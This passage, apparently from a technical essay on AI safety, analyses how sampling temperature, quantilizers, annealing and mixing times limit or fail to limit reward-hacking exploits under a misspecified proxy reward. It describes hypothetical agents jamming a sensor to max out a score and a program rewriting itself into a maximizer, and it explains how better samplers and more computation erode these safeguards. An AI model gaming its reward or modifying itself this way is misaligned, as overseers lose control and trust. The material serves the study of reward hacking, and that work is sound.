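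An inaccurate model weakens the bound. If the model makes a harmful action m times as likely as the trusted people do, the limit on the quantilizer's harm from that action becomes m/q times the harm from theirs. A model trained on few examples of a behavior can easily assign it a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in a billion. A 1% quantilizer could then take the action 100,000 times as often as the people it imitates, and ordinary samples from the model would not reveal the problem.

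## Barriers, metastable trapping and mixing times

Most of the calculations above assume that the agent draws exactly from its target distribution. With a short list of actions, a program can do this by summing over them to compute Z. When the actions are long texts or vary continuously, the program usually runs a random walk instead, whose position approximates a draw from the Gibbs distribution after enough steps. If low-reward actions surround an exploit, the walk can take a very long time to reach the exploit, or to leave it once there.

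### The Langevin and Metropolis rules

A Langevin sampler moves a continuous action a little way uphill on the reward and adds random noise:

a_{k+1} = a_k + η ∇r(a_k) + √(2η/β) ξ_k

Here η is the step size, ∇r gives the direction and steepness of the fastest increase in reward, and ξ_k is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. If the base distribution is not uniform, (1/β) log π₀(a) is added to the reward inside the gradient. Without the noise, the rule is ordinary gradient ascent. The noise shrinks as β grows, so the walk moves to lower-reward actions less often. As η approaches zero, the walk's stationary distribution converges to the Gibbs distribution, as Berglund (2011) explains in *Kramers' law*, a review of the mathematics of barrier crossing.

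A Langevin sampler with an ordinary step size η spreads out too much. On a reward peak with curvature c, its variance settles at 1/(1 − ηc/2) times the Gibbs value. For η = 0.1, the variance is 5% too high on a gentle peak with c = 1 and four times the Gibbs value on a sharp one with c = 15. When c exceeds 20, the sampler overshoots the top by more at each step and cannot stay there. Large steps can therefore make it miss the sharpest exploits at any β.

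The Metropolis rule corrects this error and also works for texts and other discrete actions. From its current action a, the program proposes a random change to a new action a′ and accepts it with probability

min(1, [π₀(a′)/π₀(a)] · exp(β (r(a′) − r(a))))

If the program rejects the proposal, it stays at a for that step. The formula contains only a ratio of two Gibbs probabilities, so the normalizing constant Z cancels. With a uniform base distribution, the program always accepts a proposal that raises the reward. It accepts one that lowers the reward by 2 about 14% of the time at β = 1, and about once in 22,000 tries at β = 5.

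The acceptance rule leaves the Gibbs distribution π unchanged because, under π, equal probability flows in both directions between every pair of actions. If a move from a to a′ is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, each flow is proportional to the smaller of π(a) and π(a′). When the proposal probabilities differ, as with Langevin steps, the acceptance formula needs an extra factor to correct for the difference.

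### How long a barrier delays the walk

Suppose the walk starts on one reward peak, and every route to another peak leads through lower reward. The barrier height H is the smallest drop below the starting peak that any route requires. At low temperature, the average time to cross is approximately

T ≈ C · exp(βH)

The exponential, known to physicists as Arrhenius' law, comes from nineteenth-century work on chemical reactions. The Eyring–Kramers law also gives the value of C. In one dimension, C = 2π/√(c₁c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are the curvatures at the starting peak and at the lowest point of the route. In several dimensions, a broader pass between the peaks shortens the wait and a broader starting peak lengthens it. Berglund dates the first full proof of the Eyring–Kramers law to 2004.

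The proof that the escape time is exponential treats the walk as making repeated attempts to reach the pass. In any fixed stretch of time, the noise pushes the walk from the peak down to the pass with probability roughly exp(−βH). A failed attempt leaves the walk back near the peak, so the average number of attempts is about exp(βH).

The table uses 1 for both curvatures, a step size of 0.01 and a speed of 1,000 steps per second. The law is exact only in the low-temperature limit, so the top row is the least accurate.

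| βH | exp(βH) | Average wait | Chance of crossing within a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 93 seconds | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 3.8 hours | 7% |
| 20 | 485 million | 9.7 years | 0.0003% |

A modest error in estimating H or β can thus mean that a predicted wait of years is really one of hours. The waiting time also varies widely around its average. Berglund cites a theorem that it follows an exponential distribution at low temperature, so an agent that has avoided an exploit for nine years has the same expected wait ahead of it as on its first day. If 10,000 copies of the agent run independently at βH = 20, the first of them crosses after about 8.5 hours on average.

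Some samplers give the walk momentum, which carries it through small dips. Lee, Ramil and Seo (2025), in *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process*, proved that the average crossing time still has the factor exp(βH), with a different C. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Law for the Hypoelliptic Third-Order Langevin Diffusion*, added another layer of smoothing between the noise and the movement, and again only C changed. When the friction and the other constants in their formulas are set to 1, the extra smoothing makes the wait about 18% shorter than with momentum alone, at every temperature. A barrier that delays a simple walk by a factor of a million delays these samplers by a similar factor.

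### An ordinary basin and a deeper exploit

Reward peaks become basins in the energy landscape. Suppose an exploit's basin is deeper than the ordinary one by Δ. An agent must climb H to get from the ordinary basin to the exploit, and H + Δ to get back. Apart from the factors C, getting back takes exp(βΔ) times as long as getting in. Raising the barrier multiplies both times by the same factor, so a barrier that delays entry to the exploit also delays escape from it.

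In equilibrium, the agent enters the exploit as often as it leaves, so the odds of finding it there equal the average time to leave divided by the average time to enter.

Suppose H = 10, Δ = 5, and the ordinary basin has 1,000 times the volume of the exploit. In suitable units, an agent that starts in the ordinary basin takes 1,000 · exp(10β) on average to enter the exploit and exp(15β) to leave it. The larger volume slows entry by a factor of 1,000 because the agent spends most of its time far from the pass.

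| β | Average time to enter | Average time to leave | Has entered by time 10⁶ | In the exploit at 10⁶ | In the exploit at 10⁹ | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 148,000 | 1,800 | 99.9% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 22 million | 3.3 million | 4.4% | 3.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 1.5 | 3.3 billion | 5.9 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% | 24% | 64% |
| 2 | 485 billion | 10.7 trillion | 0.0002% | 0.0002% | 0.2% | 95.7% |

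Raising the temperature reduces the share of time the agent spends at the exploit in the long run, but it also makes the agent find the exploit sooner. The hottest agent almost certainly visits the exploit within a million units of time, though it spends only about 1% of its time there. The coldest agent almost certainly does not visit within that time, but it would spend nearly all its time there if it ran long enough. Which temperature is safer depends on whether the agent acts on its intermediate positions. If it acts only on the last one, the chance that it is at the exploit at that moment matters. If it carries out every position as an action and one visit can do lasting harm, the chance of ever entering the exploit matters more, and a high temperature is dangerous.

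The riskiest temperature also changes with the running time. Of the four agents, the one with β = 1 is the most likely to be in the exploit at time 10⁶, and the one with β = 1.5 is the most likely at 10⁹. A safety test that ran until 10⁶ would rank β = 2 as the best setting, although that agent is the most likely to be in the exploit in the long run.

### Bottlenecks

The mixing time usually means the number of steps after which the walk's distribution is within 1/4 of its target in total variation, whatever the starting point. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A bottleneck sets a lower limit on the mixing time. Take a region S that holds at most half of the target probability, start the walk from the target distribution restricted to S, and let Φ be the probability that it leaves S on the first step. The probability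 that it leaves S within t steps is at most tΦ. To be within 1/4 of the target, the walk must be outside S with probability at least 1/4, which takes at least 1/(4Φ) steps. If every exit from S passes through low-reward states, Φ is about exp(−βH), and the mixing time grows exponentially with βH.

*Mixing time of exponential random graphs* (Bhamidi, Bresler and Sly, 2008) studies random networks in which the probability of a network rises exponentially with its numbers of triangles and other small patterns, which act as the reward. For networks of n people at high temperature, a walk that redraws one link at a time mixes in about n² log n steps. At low temperature, any walk that changes only a few links at a time needs a number of steps exponential in n to mix.

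At the high temperatures where their walk mixes quickly, the links in any fixed set are almost independent of each other, so the network is not appreciably different from one that places links at random. The reward for triangles therefore has almost no effect on the network's structure. An agent at a similarly high temperature would be easy to sample from but of little use, though this is one family of models and others may behave differently.

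### Landscapes on which sampling is easier than optimization

The slow results concern samplers that have to divide probability correctly between separate regions. At high temperature, a sampler can have an easier task than an optimizer, because it need not find the highest peak. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, proved this for energy landscapes that are bowl-shaped outside a ball of radius R and may have many basins inside it. Let d be the number of dimensions, L the fastest rate at which the slope can change, and δ the permitted error. The Langevin walk needs a number of steps proportional to at most

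exp(32LR²) · (d/δ²) · ln(d/δ²)

times a factor for how unevenly the landscape curves. On the worst landscapes of this kind, any optimizer that works from values and derivatives needs on the order of (LR²/δ)^(d/2) steps.

The optimizer's lower bound comes from a construction that fills the inner region with exponentially many small balls and puts the best point in one of them. The optimizer has to search for that ball, but the sampler can ignore it because the ball holds almost none of the probability at the given temperature.

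The energy in these formulas is −βr, so L is proportional to the inverse temperature β, and the first factor grows exponentially with β, as in Arrhenius' law. Even at LR² = 1 the factor is about 8 × 10¹³, so the theorem describes how the time grows with dimension but is of little use for estimating practical running times. Ma and colleagues also show that lowering the temperature of a Langevin walk does not avoid the difficulty that the optimizer faces. To get within δ of the best reward, the walk needs a β of about d/δ, and its running time is then exponential in d.

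In *Computational Separations between Sampling and Optimization*, Talwar (2019) gave a simpler example that does not use a walk. The actions are the points of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. The reward is r₀ at the center and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

1. Draw a point uniformly from the ball and compute its reward r.
2. Keep it with probability exp(−β(r₀ + 1 − r)), which is never above 1.
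3. If the point fails, draw again.

The point that the procedure keeps is an exact sample from the Gibbs distribution. Getting one takes at most about exp(2β) draws on average, or 403 at β = 3, in any number of dimensions. Finding a small peak in the reward can be much harder. If the reward is flat over the 20-dimensional unit ball except for a peak of radius 0.1 and height 0.1, an optimizer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of finding the peak even after 95 trillion queries. The sampler almost never picks the peak either, because it fills only 10⁻²⁰ of the ball and Gibbs weighting at β = 3 raises its probability by at most 35%.

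If that peak is an exploit, the sampler avoids it because it has a negligible share of the target distribution, so more computation does not make it more likely. The agent at β = 2 in the two-basin table also avoids an exploit, but that exploit holds 95.7% of its target distribution, and the agent would move there if it ran long enough. A designer who sees only the outputs of a short run cannot tell which case applies.

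At low temperature, however, sampling cannot be faster than optimization, because a sampler that concentrates near the best reward also solves the optimization problem. Talwar also constructs rewards that gradient ascent maximizes easily but for which sampling is NP-hard once β is large enough, so a fast sampler would give fast algorithms for thousands of problems that have no known ones. Sampling is harder here because it requires finding all the maxima and weighting them correctly, rather than finding just one. For one family of rewards, sampling switches from easy to NP-hard at a single value of β. In such cases a program could find an exploit quickly and still be far from the Gibbs distribution, so guarantees about that distribution would not cover its behavior.

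### Fast mixing within one basin

A walk can settle inside a basin long before it mixes across the whole landscape. Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, analyzed Langevin walks over the parameters of a model in training, with the training error as the energy. For any local minimum of the error, a cold enough walk that starts at distance r does one of two things with high probability. Either it strays from the path towards that minimum within a time of

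(2/m) · ln(8r/δ)

or it comes within about δ of the minimum by then and stays for a time that can be exponential in the number of dimensions. Here m is the smallest curvature at the minimum. With m = 1, r = 1 and δ = 0.01, the short time is 13.4 units. This time does not depend on the number of dimensions, although the theorem requires a β that grows with it.

*Metastable Mixing of Markov Chains* (Bresler, Nagaraj and Nichani, 2022) studies how the walk over the random networks behaves from a good starting point. If one density of links is best, and the walk starts from a network with links placed at random at that density, it comes within an exponentially small distance of the low-temperature target in about n² log n steps. Trapping regions still exist, but they hold almost none of the target probability, so the walk can get this close without visiting them.

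Their theorem supports the case for sampling when ordinary behavior holds nearly all the probability, because a walk that starts there quickly gives almost the right distribution, even if there are traps elsewhere. When the exploit holds most of the probability, a walk from the same start quickly settles into a distribution that leaves the exploit out. Bresler and colleagues note that an initial error in how much probability each trapping region gets can last for exponential time. Within the region of ordinary behavior, rewards stop drifting and repeated runs give similar results, so the usual checks suggest that the walk has converged.

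### Slow mixing as a safeguard

An agent that takes trillions of steps to reach an exploit is safe in practice as long as the conditions, including its starting point, stay the same. In the two-basin example at β = 2, an agent that starts in the exploit stays there for 10.7 trillion units of time on average, over twenty times as long as an agent that starts outside it takes to enter. An agent can start in the exploit if it resumes from an earlier high-scoring answer or copies one from another agent.

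The proposals matter just as much, because the barrier exists only for a sampler that has to pass through the intermediate states. Suppose a Metropolis sampler instead proposes a fresh draw from the base distribution at every step, and the exploit has a base probability of about 1 in 1,000. The sampler proposes the exploit after about 1,000 steps and always accepts it, because the reward is higher. To leave, it has to accept a drop of 5 in reward, which takes about 22,000 proposals at β = 2. The exploit's long-run share is still 95.7%, but the wait to reach it falls from 485 billion steps to about 1,000. Faria and Smith's sampler lies between the two cases, since it rewrites an answer from a random point onwards and can change a few words or nearly all of them.

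In low dimensions, drawing uniform guesses and accepting or rejecting each one can be faster than crossing a barrier. Son (2026), in *Rapid convergence of Langevin AIS for multimodal distributions on ℝᵈ*, points out that on a bounded space this method needs on the order of β^(d/2) guesses per sample. At β = 20 in 10 dimensions, that is about 3 million guesses, while crossing a barrier of height 1 takes a time of about 485 million, ignoring constants in both. In 100 dimensions, the method needs about 10⁶⁵ guesses, so crossing the barrier is faster.

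The third condition is the amount of computation. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies Langevin steps to the numbers from which a language model picks its tokens, to target the reward-weighted Gibbs distribution. Starting from random noise converged slowly, so the method starts from one of the base model's own answers and takes a fixed number of steps, typically fewer than convergence requires. On 520 harmful requests, it improved on the next-best method by up to 77.5% in relative terms.

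In such a system, how far the answers move from the base model depends on the number of steps as well as the inverse temperature. Anyone who adds steps to get better scores also weakens whatever protection the short run gave. Soft best-of-n with few draws had the same weakness.

A designer who relies on slow mixing would therefore have to control the starting point, the proposals and the computation, and estimate H for an exploit that nobody has found. A low density ratio limits harm even if the designer knows nothing about the landscape.

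### Samplers built to cross barriers

Researchers treat trapping as a defect. Ki, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Soft-Policy Sampling via Langevin Dynamics*, built an agent that chooses each action by a Langevin walk on its estimate of long-run reward. On a two-dimensional test problem with several peaks, the walks scattered or stayed on lower peaks. Raising β, the inverse temperature on which the trade-offs between reward and safety depend, hardly changed the result.

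Their remedy is to train the same network to predict the average reward of the actions near a given point, at about ten levels of blur. The walk starts on the most blurred landscape, where the peaks merge, and moves to progressively sharper ones. On the test problem, it found all four of the best peaks and responded to β as the Gibbs formula predicts. Over nine simulated robot tasks, the average normalized score rose from 63.4 for the plain walk to 95.5. Those benchmarks treat the given reward as correct, so they can't show any harm from better sampling. With a misspecified reward, better sampling would also help the agent find exploits.

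Blurring lowers narrow exploits more than broad ones. In d dimensions, averaging a Gaussian peak of width s over Gaussian noise of width σ leaves a fraction (s/√(s² + σ²))^d of its height. In six dimensions, a peak one third as wide as the noise keeps about a thousandth of its height. The walk therefore moves toward broad exploits first and may finish without finding a narrow one.

*Sampling from Energy-based Policies using Diffusion* (Jain, Akhound-Sadegh and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) trains a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in stages. At each stage, the model moves the action in the direction that raises the logarithm of the average of exp(reward) over randomly chosen nearby actions, as sampling from a blurred Gibbs distribution requires. Suppose one nearby action in 100 is an exploit with a reward 10 higher than the rest. It raises the average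 reward by only 0.1 but the logarithm of the average exponential by 5.4. A narrow exploit can therefore attract this sampler while the noise is still large, if one of the sampled actions hits it. In mazes with two goals, the trained agent learned to reach both from the same start, whereas an agent that draws its actions from a bell curve can represent only one peak at a time.

Some energy-based robot controllers sample too briefly for the Gibbs distribution to describe their behavior. The controller in *EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a random movement and lowers the movement's energy step by step. Its updates resemble Langevin steps, but the paper defines the policy as the movement with the lowest energy, which makes the controller a maximizer in principle. During training, momentum, random step sizes, a varying number of steps and noise that shrinks by a factor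 of 100 help the search escape poor local minima.

On some tasks, two search steps matched the success rate of a diffusion-based controller that took 100. A search this short mostly descends into the nearest basin. If one starting point in 1,000 leads downhill to an exploit, the robot ends there about 0.1% of the time, however deep the exploit is. This biases the search toward wide basins, and a longer or more thorough search would weaken the bias.

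Parallel tempering attacks barriers most directly. It runs several copies of the walk at once, from hot to cold, and now and then offers to exchange the positions of two neighboring copies. The program accepts the exchange with probability

min(1, exp((β_cold − β_hot) · (r_hot − r_cold)))

where r_hot and r_cold are the rewards of the hot and cold copies' current actions. If the hot copy has the higher reward, the exchange always happens. The hot copies cross barriers easily, and each high-scoring action they find moves down to the colder copies. This combines the quick discovery in the top row of the two-basin table with the large long-run share in the bottom row.

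*Rapid convergence of tempering chains to multimodal Gibbs measures* (Son, 2026) proves that the time parallel tempering needs grows no faster than about β¹¹, while the time a single walk needs grows exponentially with β. Ignoring constants, β¹¹ falls below exp(β) only above β = 41, so the theorem tells us more about scaling than about speed in practice. The method doesn't require knowing where the basins are, but the proof requires every basin to hold a non-negligible share of the probability at all the temperatures used. In the two-basin example, the exploit has at least 1.2% of the probability between β = 0.5 and β = 2.

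Other theorems cover simulated tempering, in which a single walk changes its own temperature. Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Conditions for rapid mixing of parallel and simulated tempering on multimodal distributions*, gave conditions under which both kinds of tempering mix quickly, with an example where an ordinary Metropolis walk does not. *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) proves that, for certain mixtures of separate peaks, the mixing time grows only polynomially with the dimension and the distance between the peaks. Neighboring temperatures have to be close together, and in 100 dimensions β can rise by at most 10% from one level to the next.

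Narrow exploits in many dimensions remain hard to find. *Time-complexity of sampling from a multimodal distribution using sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) cites a proof that tempering slows exponentially with dimension when the peaks have different widths. If an exploit is half as wide as the ordinary peak in each of 100 dimensions, a hot copy is about 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely to be on it than on the ordinary peak. The cold target still gives the exploit more than half the probability once βΔ exceeds 100 ln 2, or about 69. The sampler may then run for years without visiting the exploit unless someone starts it from a better-scoring answer.

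## Lowering the temperature over time

A hot walk crosses barriers easily but barely responds to reward, while a cold walk responds strongly but tends to stay near where it started. Simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, starts hot and cools as it goes. In an agent, this means raising β during the search, so that the walk first ranges over all the actions and then settles on high-scoring ones. If the cooling is slow enough and never stops, the agent becomes a maximizer, so any protection against exploits has to come from cooling too fast or stopping early.

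### Where complete cooling leads

Hwang (1980), in *Laplace's Method Revisited*, studied what happens to a Gibbs distribution as β goes to infinity. All the probability moves to the actions with the highest proxy reward. If several separate peaks tie for the highest reward, they share the probability unequally. Bras (2021), in *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum*, gives the shares from Hwang's result for a uniform base distribution:

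weight of a peak ∝ 1 / √(det H)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy at the peak, and its determinant is large when the peak is sharply curved. The formula follows from approximating the reward near each peak as quadratic. The integral of the Gibbs factor over a d-dimensional peak is then (2π/β)^(d/2) / √(det H), and the factor containing β is the same for every peak. If the base distribution is not uniform, each peak's weight is also multiplied by the base density there.

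Flatter peaks therefore get more probability, but as β increases, any difference in height eventually outweighs flatness. In the earlier example of two peaks in 20 dimensions, the wider one gets about a million times as much probability if the two are equally high. If the narrow peak is higher by only 0.1, the two have equal probability at β = 139, and the narrow one has nearly all of it soon after.

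Ties occur when a score has a ceiling, and they can favor exploits. Suppose a jammed sensor gives the top score whatever the agent does with three of its controls, while honest success requires setting every control precisely. Each control that must be set precisely reduces an outcome's relative probability by a factor of 1/√β, and jamming the sensor avoids three of these factors. Raising β from 1 to 10,000 therefore multiplies the odds of jamming the sensor rather than succeeding honestly by about a million.

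A low ceiling on rewards can also make it safe to lower the temperature to zero. If a share q of the base distribution reaches the ceiling, the agent at zero temperature draws from that share in proportion to the base probabilities, which makes it a q-quantilizer. In the example of a million sentences and one bad one, clipping all rewards at 99 makes this agent pick the bad sentence about once in 10,000 draws instead of every time.

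### How slowly the walk has to cool

A walk follows this limit only if it cools slowly enough to keep crossing barriers. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found how slow that is for a finite set of actions. Let d* be the depth of the deepest trap that is not a global optimum. More precisely, it is the smallest number such that every action has a route to a highest-reward action that never drops more than d* below the starting reward. Let the temperature at step k be

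T = c / ln(1 + k), which means β = ln(1 + k) / c

The chance that the walk is at a highest-reward action tends to 1 exactly when c is at least d*.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain the condition by counting attempts to escape from the deepest trap. An attempt at step k succeeds with probability about exp(−βd*), which equals (1 + k)^(−d*/c) under this schedule. If c is at least d*, these probabilities sum to infinity, so the walk is certain to escape eventually. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and the walk may stay in the trap forever.

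In the two-basin example of the previous section, the agent has to climb a barrier of 10 to get from the ordinary basin to the exploit, so d* = 10. The exploit's depth of 15 does not affect d*, because the exploit is the global optimum. If c ≥ 10, the theorem guarantees that the probability of the agent being in the exploit approaches 1. When a reward is misspecified, annealing can therefore lead the agent to an exploit because it converges to the global optimum.

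The guarantee requires very slow cooling. With c = d*, reaching a temperature of d*/20 takes about e²⁰, or 485 million, steps. Reaching half that temperature takes the square of that number, about 2 × 10¹⁷. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis add that the constants in the known convergence rates are too large to prove that annealing is better than checking every action in turn. In 1992 they knew of no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature instead of holding it constant.

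They also recommend that the program record the best action it has found. This is sensible for optimization, but it removes the protection of a high temperature. The hottest agent in the two-basin example spends little time in the exploit but almost certainly visits it, so a program that returns the best recorded action would almost always return the exploit.

### Fast cooling and freezing

In practice, people lower the temperature much faster than Hajek's schedule does, often by multiplying it by a fixed factor at each step. With a factor of 0.999, the temperature falls to a twentieth of its starting value in about 3,000 steps. In the tests that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review, this kind of cooling did better than the best specialized methods on some problems and worse on others.

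A walk that cools this fast can freeze, meaning it stops crossing barriers before it has found the best basin. *Piecewise deterministic simulated annealing* (2014) proves that a related process, when cooled fast, ends up trapped near a local optimum with probability 1, and that it can get trapped near any of them.

The two-basin example shows how the speed of cooling affects the risk. Suppose β rises steadily from 0 to 2. Solving the equations for the flow between the basins gives the following results.

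| Time spent cooling | Chance of ending in the exploit | β at which an exact sampler has the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.9% | 0.45 |
| 10⁶ | 4.2% | 0.76 |
| 10⁸ | 18% | 1.07 |
| 10¹⁰ | 54% | 1.41 |
| Unlimited | 95.7% | 2 |

The walk freezes, meaning it stops moving between basins, once the expected wait for the next crossing exceeds the time left. Its chance of being in each basin then stays close to what it was when it froze, while its position within the basin keeps responding to the falling temperature. Judging by the final β of 2 alone would therefore overestimate the risk in the first four rows.

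Here fast cooling protects the agent because the exploit is the small, deep basin. If the large basin were the exploit and the small one were excellent behavior, the agent that cools in 10⁴ units of time would end in the exploit 99% of the time, and the one that takes 10¹⁰ would end there 46% of the time, so slow cooling would be safer. Volume matters most when the walk freezes early, so fast cooling helps against sharp exploits, like the scoring bug, but does little against broad ones, like circling for power-ups. The theorems don't show which kind of exploit is more common.

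On rugged landscapes with many basins, extra cooling time can bring little improvement. *Residual energies after slow cooling of disordered systems* (1986) argues that the excess energy left after cooling typically falls only as a power of 1/ln(time). *Cooling-rate dependence for the spin-glass ground-state energy* (1986) reports simulations of five models of disordered magnets. In three of them, including a three-dimensional one, the excess was inversely proportional to the logarithm of the cooling time, so halving it requires squaring the time. In the two-dimensional models, the excess fell roughly as the fourth root of the cooling rate, so cooling 16 times more slowly halves it. If a real reward landscape resembles those of the first three models, an annealed agent will stay well short of the most extreme exploits for any realistic amount of computation, though it may still find lesser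 ones.

Better algorithms weaken this protection, as they weaken the protection that slow mixing provides. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) describes a walk that escapes from local optima under cooling schedules that can trap the standard walk.

### How often true reward falls as pressure rises

Computing the agent's policy exactly at each temperature shows the effect of temperature without any freezing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) does this for many small decision problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random environments with up to 512 states. Each problem has a true reward and an unrelated reward, both drawn at random, and ten proxies made by mixing the two in different proportions.

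They set the pressure either by adding a bonus for randomness, with coefficient α, to the reward, or by sampling each action from a Gibbs distribution based on its long-run reward, at temperature α. In both cases β = 1/α and the base distribution is uniform. They report the pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 for a random agent to 1 for a maximizer. Their description of the experiment gives λ as −log x, but that would put some values of λ above 1, so the formula must be meant for α. On that reading, the settings run from λ = 0.01 to λ = 0.99, or from about β = 0.2 to about β = 100.

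In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward was lower at the highest pressure than at some milder setting. The two ways of setting the pressure gave similar results. When the proxy was further from the true reward, the true reward peaked at a lower pressure and dropped more. The number of states made no clear difference. The drops were mostly small. In the follow-up experiments, the average drop, including cases with no drop, was generally below 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies.

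These figures support the view that a maximizer is often the best agent even when its reward is wrong. But randomly drawn rewards on small problems rarely contain an exploit that scores far above everything else and has a tiny base probability. The 19.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often a capable agent with a learned reward model would go wrong.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

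Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Optimization starts by moving straight in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, for instance because some action's probability has fallen to zero, it must turn to follow the face. After that turn, increasing the proxy reward may reduce the true reward.

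Their rule for stopping needs one input, an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case, it makes an angle φ + θ with the true reward, and the true reward falls if this exceeds 90°. That gives the rule:

stop when (gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's direction vector and also the fastest possible rate of gain. At θ = 30°, optimization stops once the rate of gain falls below half its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate of gain falls steadily along the path, this stopping point has the best worst-case true reward on the path. Anyone implementing the rule should follow the theorem, because the printed pseudocode appears to have the comparison the wrong way round.

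For a single choice with a uniform base distribution, the cosine of this angle is the correlation between proxy and true utility. The first straight stretch of the path then consists of chi-squared policies, whose weights grow linearly with reward. In the sentence example, a correlation of 0.28 means an angle of 74°, so the rule allows almost no turning after that stretch.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it lost 10% of the true reward in random environments and about 44% in grids where the agent has to avoid a cliff. In about four out of five cases there was no drop to prevent, so stopping early could not help. If the assumed θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds and the agent may do as badly as a maximizer.

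Karwowski and colleagues also suggest that, at the stopping point, designers measure the true reward more accurately, update the proxy, lower θ and continue. They prove that this procedure ends at the optimal policy for the true reward, provided that repeated measurement can shrink θ to zero.

### Who sets the final temperature

Some systems set β automatically. Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, can adjust the temperature to keep the policy's entropy (the logarithm of the effective number of actions) near a target. It raises β when the policy is more random than the target and lowers β when the policy is less random. If a new reward model doubles all the scores, the algorithm halves β and the behavior stays the same, which prevents one of the accidents described earlier.

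An entropy target controls how varied the actions are, regardless of whether they are exploits. For example, there might be a million equally good actions and one exploit that scores higher by Δ, with the target set to 6.9 nats, half the maximum entropy. The policy's entropy stays above the target until the exploit has a probability of about 55%, so the algorithm keeps raising β until then, however small Δ is. If the exploit has a thousand versions with the same score, the entropy falls to the target only when the policy always picks an exploit.

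When people do set β, their measurements favour colder settings. The slope of mean proxy reward with respect to β is the variance of the reward among the sampler's own outputs. This variance is never negative, so raising β either improves the score or leaves it unchanged. In the boat example, raising β from 1 to 1.1 increases the score by 6% but lowers true utility by 0.5%. A team tracking the score would probably miss that loss. Several such steps bring the boat to β = 2, where true utility has fallen by more than half.

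An agent that can modify itself may turn itself into a maximizer. Suppose the boat's program can rewrite itself as a maximizer before a series of five races, and this option has a base probability of one in a million. The rewritten program would earn a total of 25 points instead of 7. A Gibbs sampler at β = 1 that scores plans by their expected total would multiply the odds of this option by e¹⁸, about 66 million, and choose it 98.5% of the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% of plans would choose it at most once in 10,000 draws.

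The conclusion depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that judged its plans by J, the expected reward minus the penalty for moving away from the base distribution, would have a good reason to keep its temperature, because always circling lowers J from 1.20 to −1.91 per race. But training with a KL penalty only makes a model's behavior resemble the Gibbs distribution. It doesn't ensure that a model capable of planning its own modification would subtract the penalty when judging its plans.

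### Tying the temperature to measured error

Designers under pressure to keep lowering the temperature can instead set it by measuring how much the proxy overrates actions. They draw actions from the base distribution, have people judge their true utility, and compute an upper bound k on the average overrating, counting underrated actions as zero. If the density ratio of the Gibbs distribution to the base distribution never exceeds M, mean true utility under the Gibbs distribution is at least the mean proxy reward minus kM. The designers then choose the temperature that maximizes this lower bound.

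For example, suppose the proxy rewards follow a standard normal distribution clipped at 4, and no action is overrated by more than 8. If people check n random actions and find none overrated, they can be 95% confident that less than a fraction 3/n of all actions are overrated. Multiplying this fraction by 8 gives k = 24/n. For the Gibbs sampler, the general cap on the density ratio is M = exp(4β).

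| Actions checked, none overrated | k | Best quantilizer | Guaranteed utility | Best β for Gibbs | Guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.1 | top 18% | 0.90 | 0 | none above the base |
| 2,400 | 0.01 | top 2.6% | 1.94 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 24,000 | 0.001 | top 0.33% | 2.72 | 1.38 | 1.13 |

Testing the proxy more thoroughly therefore lets the team lower the temperature and improve performance without ignoring the limit. The method works less well for a Gibbs sampler because its density ratio can grow exponentially with β.

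The guarantee requires reliable judgments of true utility, because the checks miss any exploit that fools the judges. It also requires a known limit on the size of an error. If actions could be overrated by 800 instead of 8, the same guarantee would take a hundred times as many checks. The checked actions must also come from the distribution that the agent will use as its base. A uniform distribution over plans would be a poor choice, because useful plans are so rare in it that the agent would need a very small q, and therefore an extremely accurate proxy.

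Even with this measurement, a team would still be tempted to lower the temperature further than the rule allows. After 2,400 clean checks, the rule limits the quantilizer to the top 2.6%, with a mean score of 2.3. Moving to the top 0.33% would raise the mean score to 3.0, and would do no harm if the proxy has no serious errors. A team under competitive pressure would have to give up that gain because of an error it has never observed.

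## Long tasks and repeated choices

A temperature that makes exploits rare in a single decision may not keep them rare over a long task. If each decision carries an independent risk ε of an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit in n decisions is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is 1% after 100 decisions and 63% after 10,000.

### Small risks over many decisions

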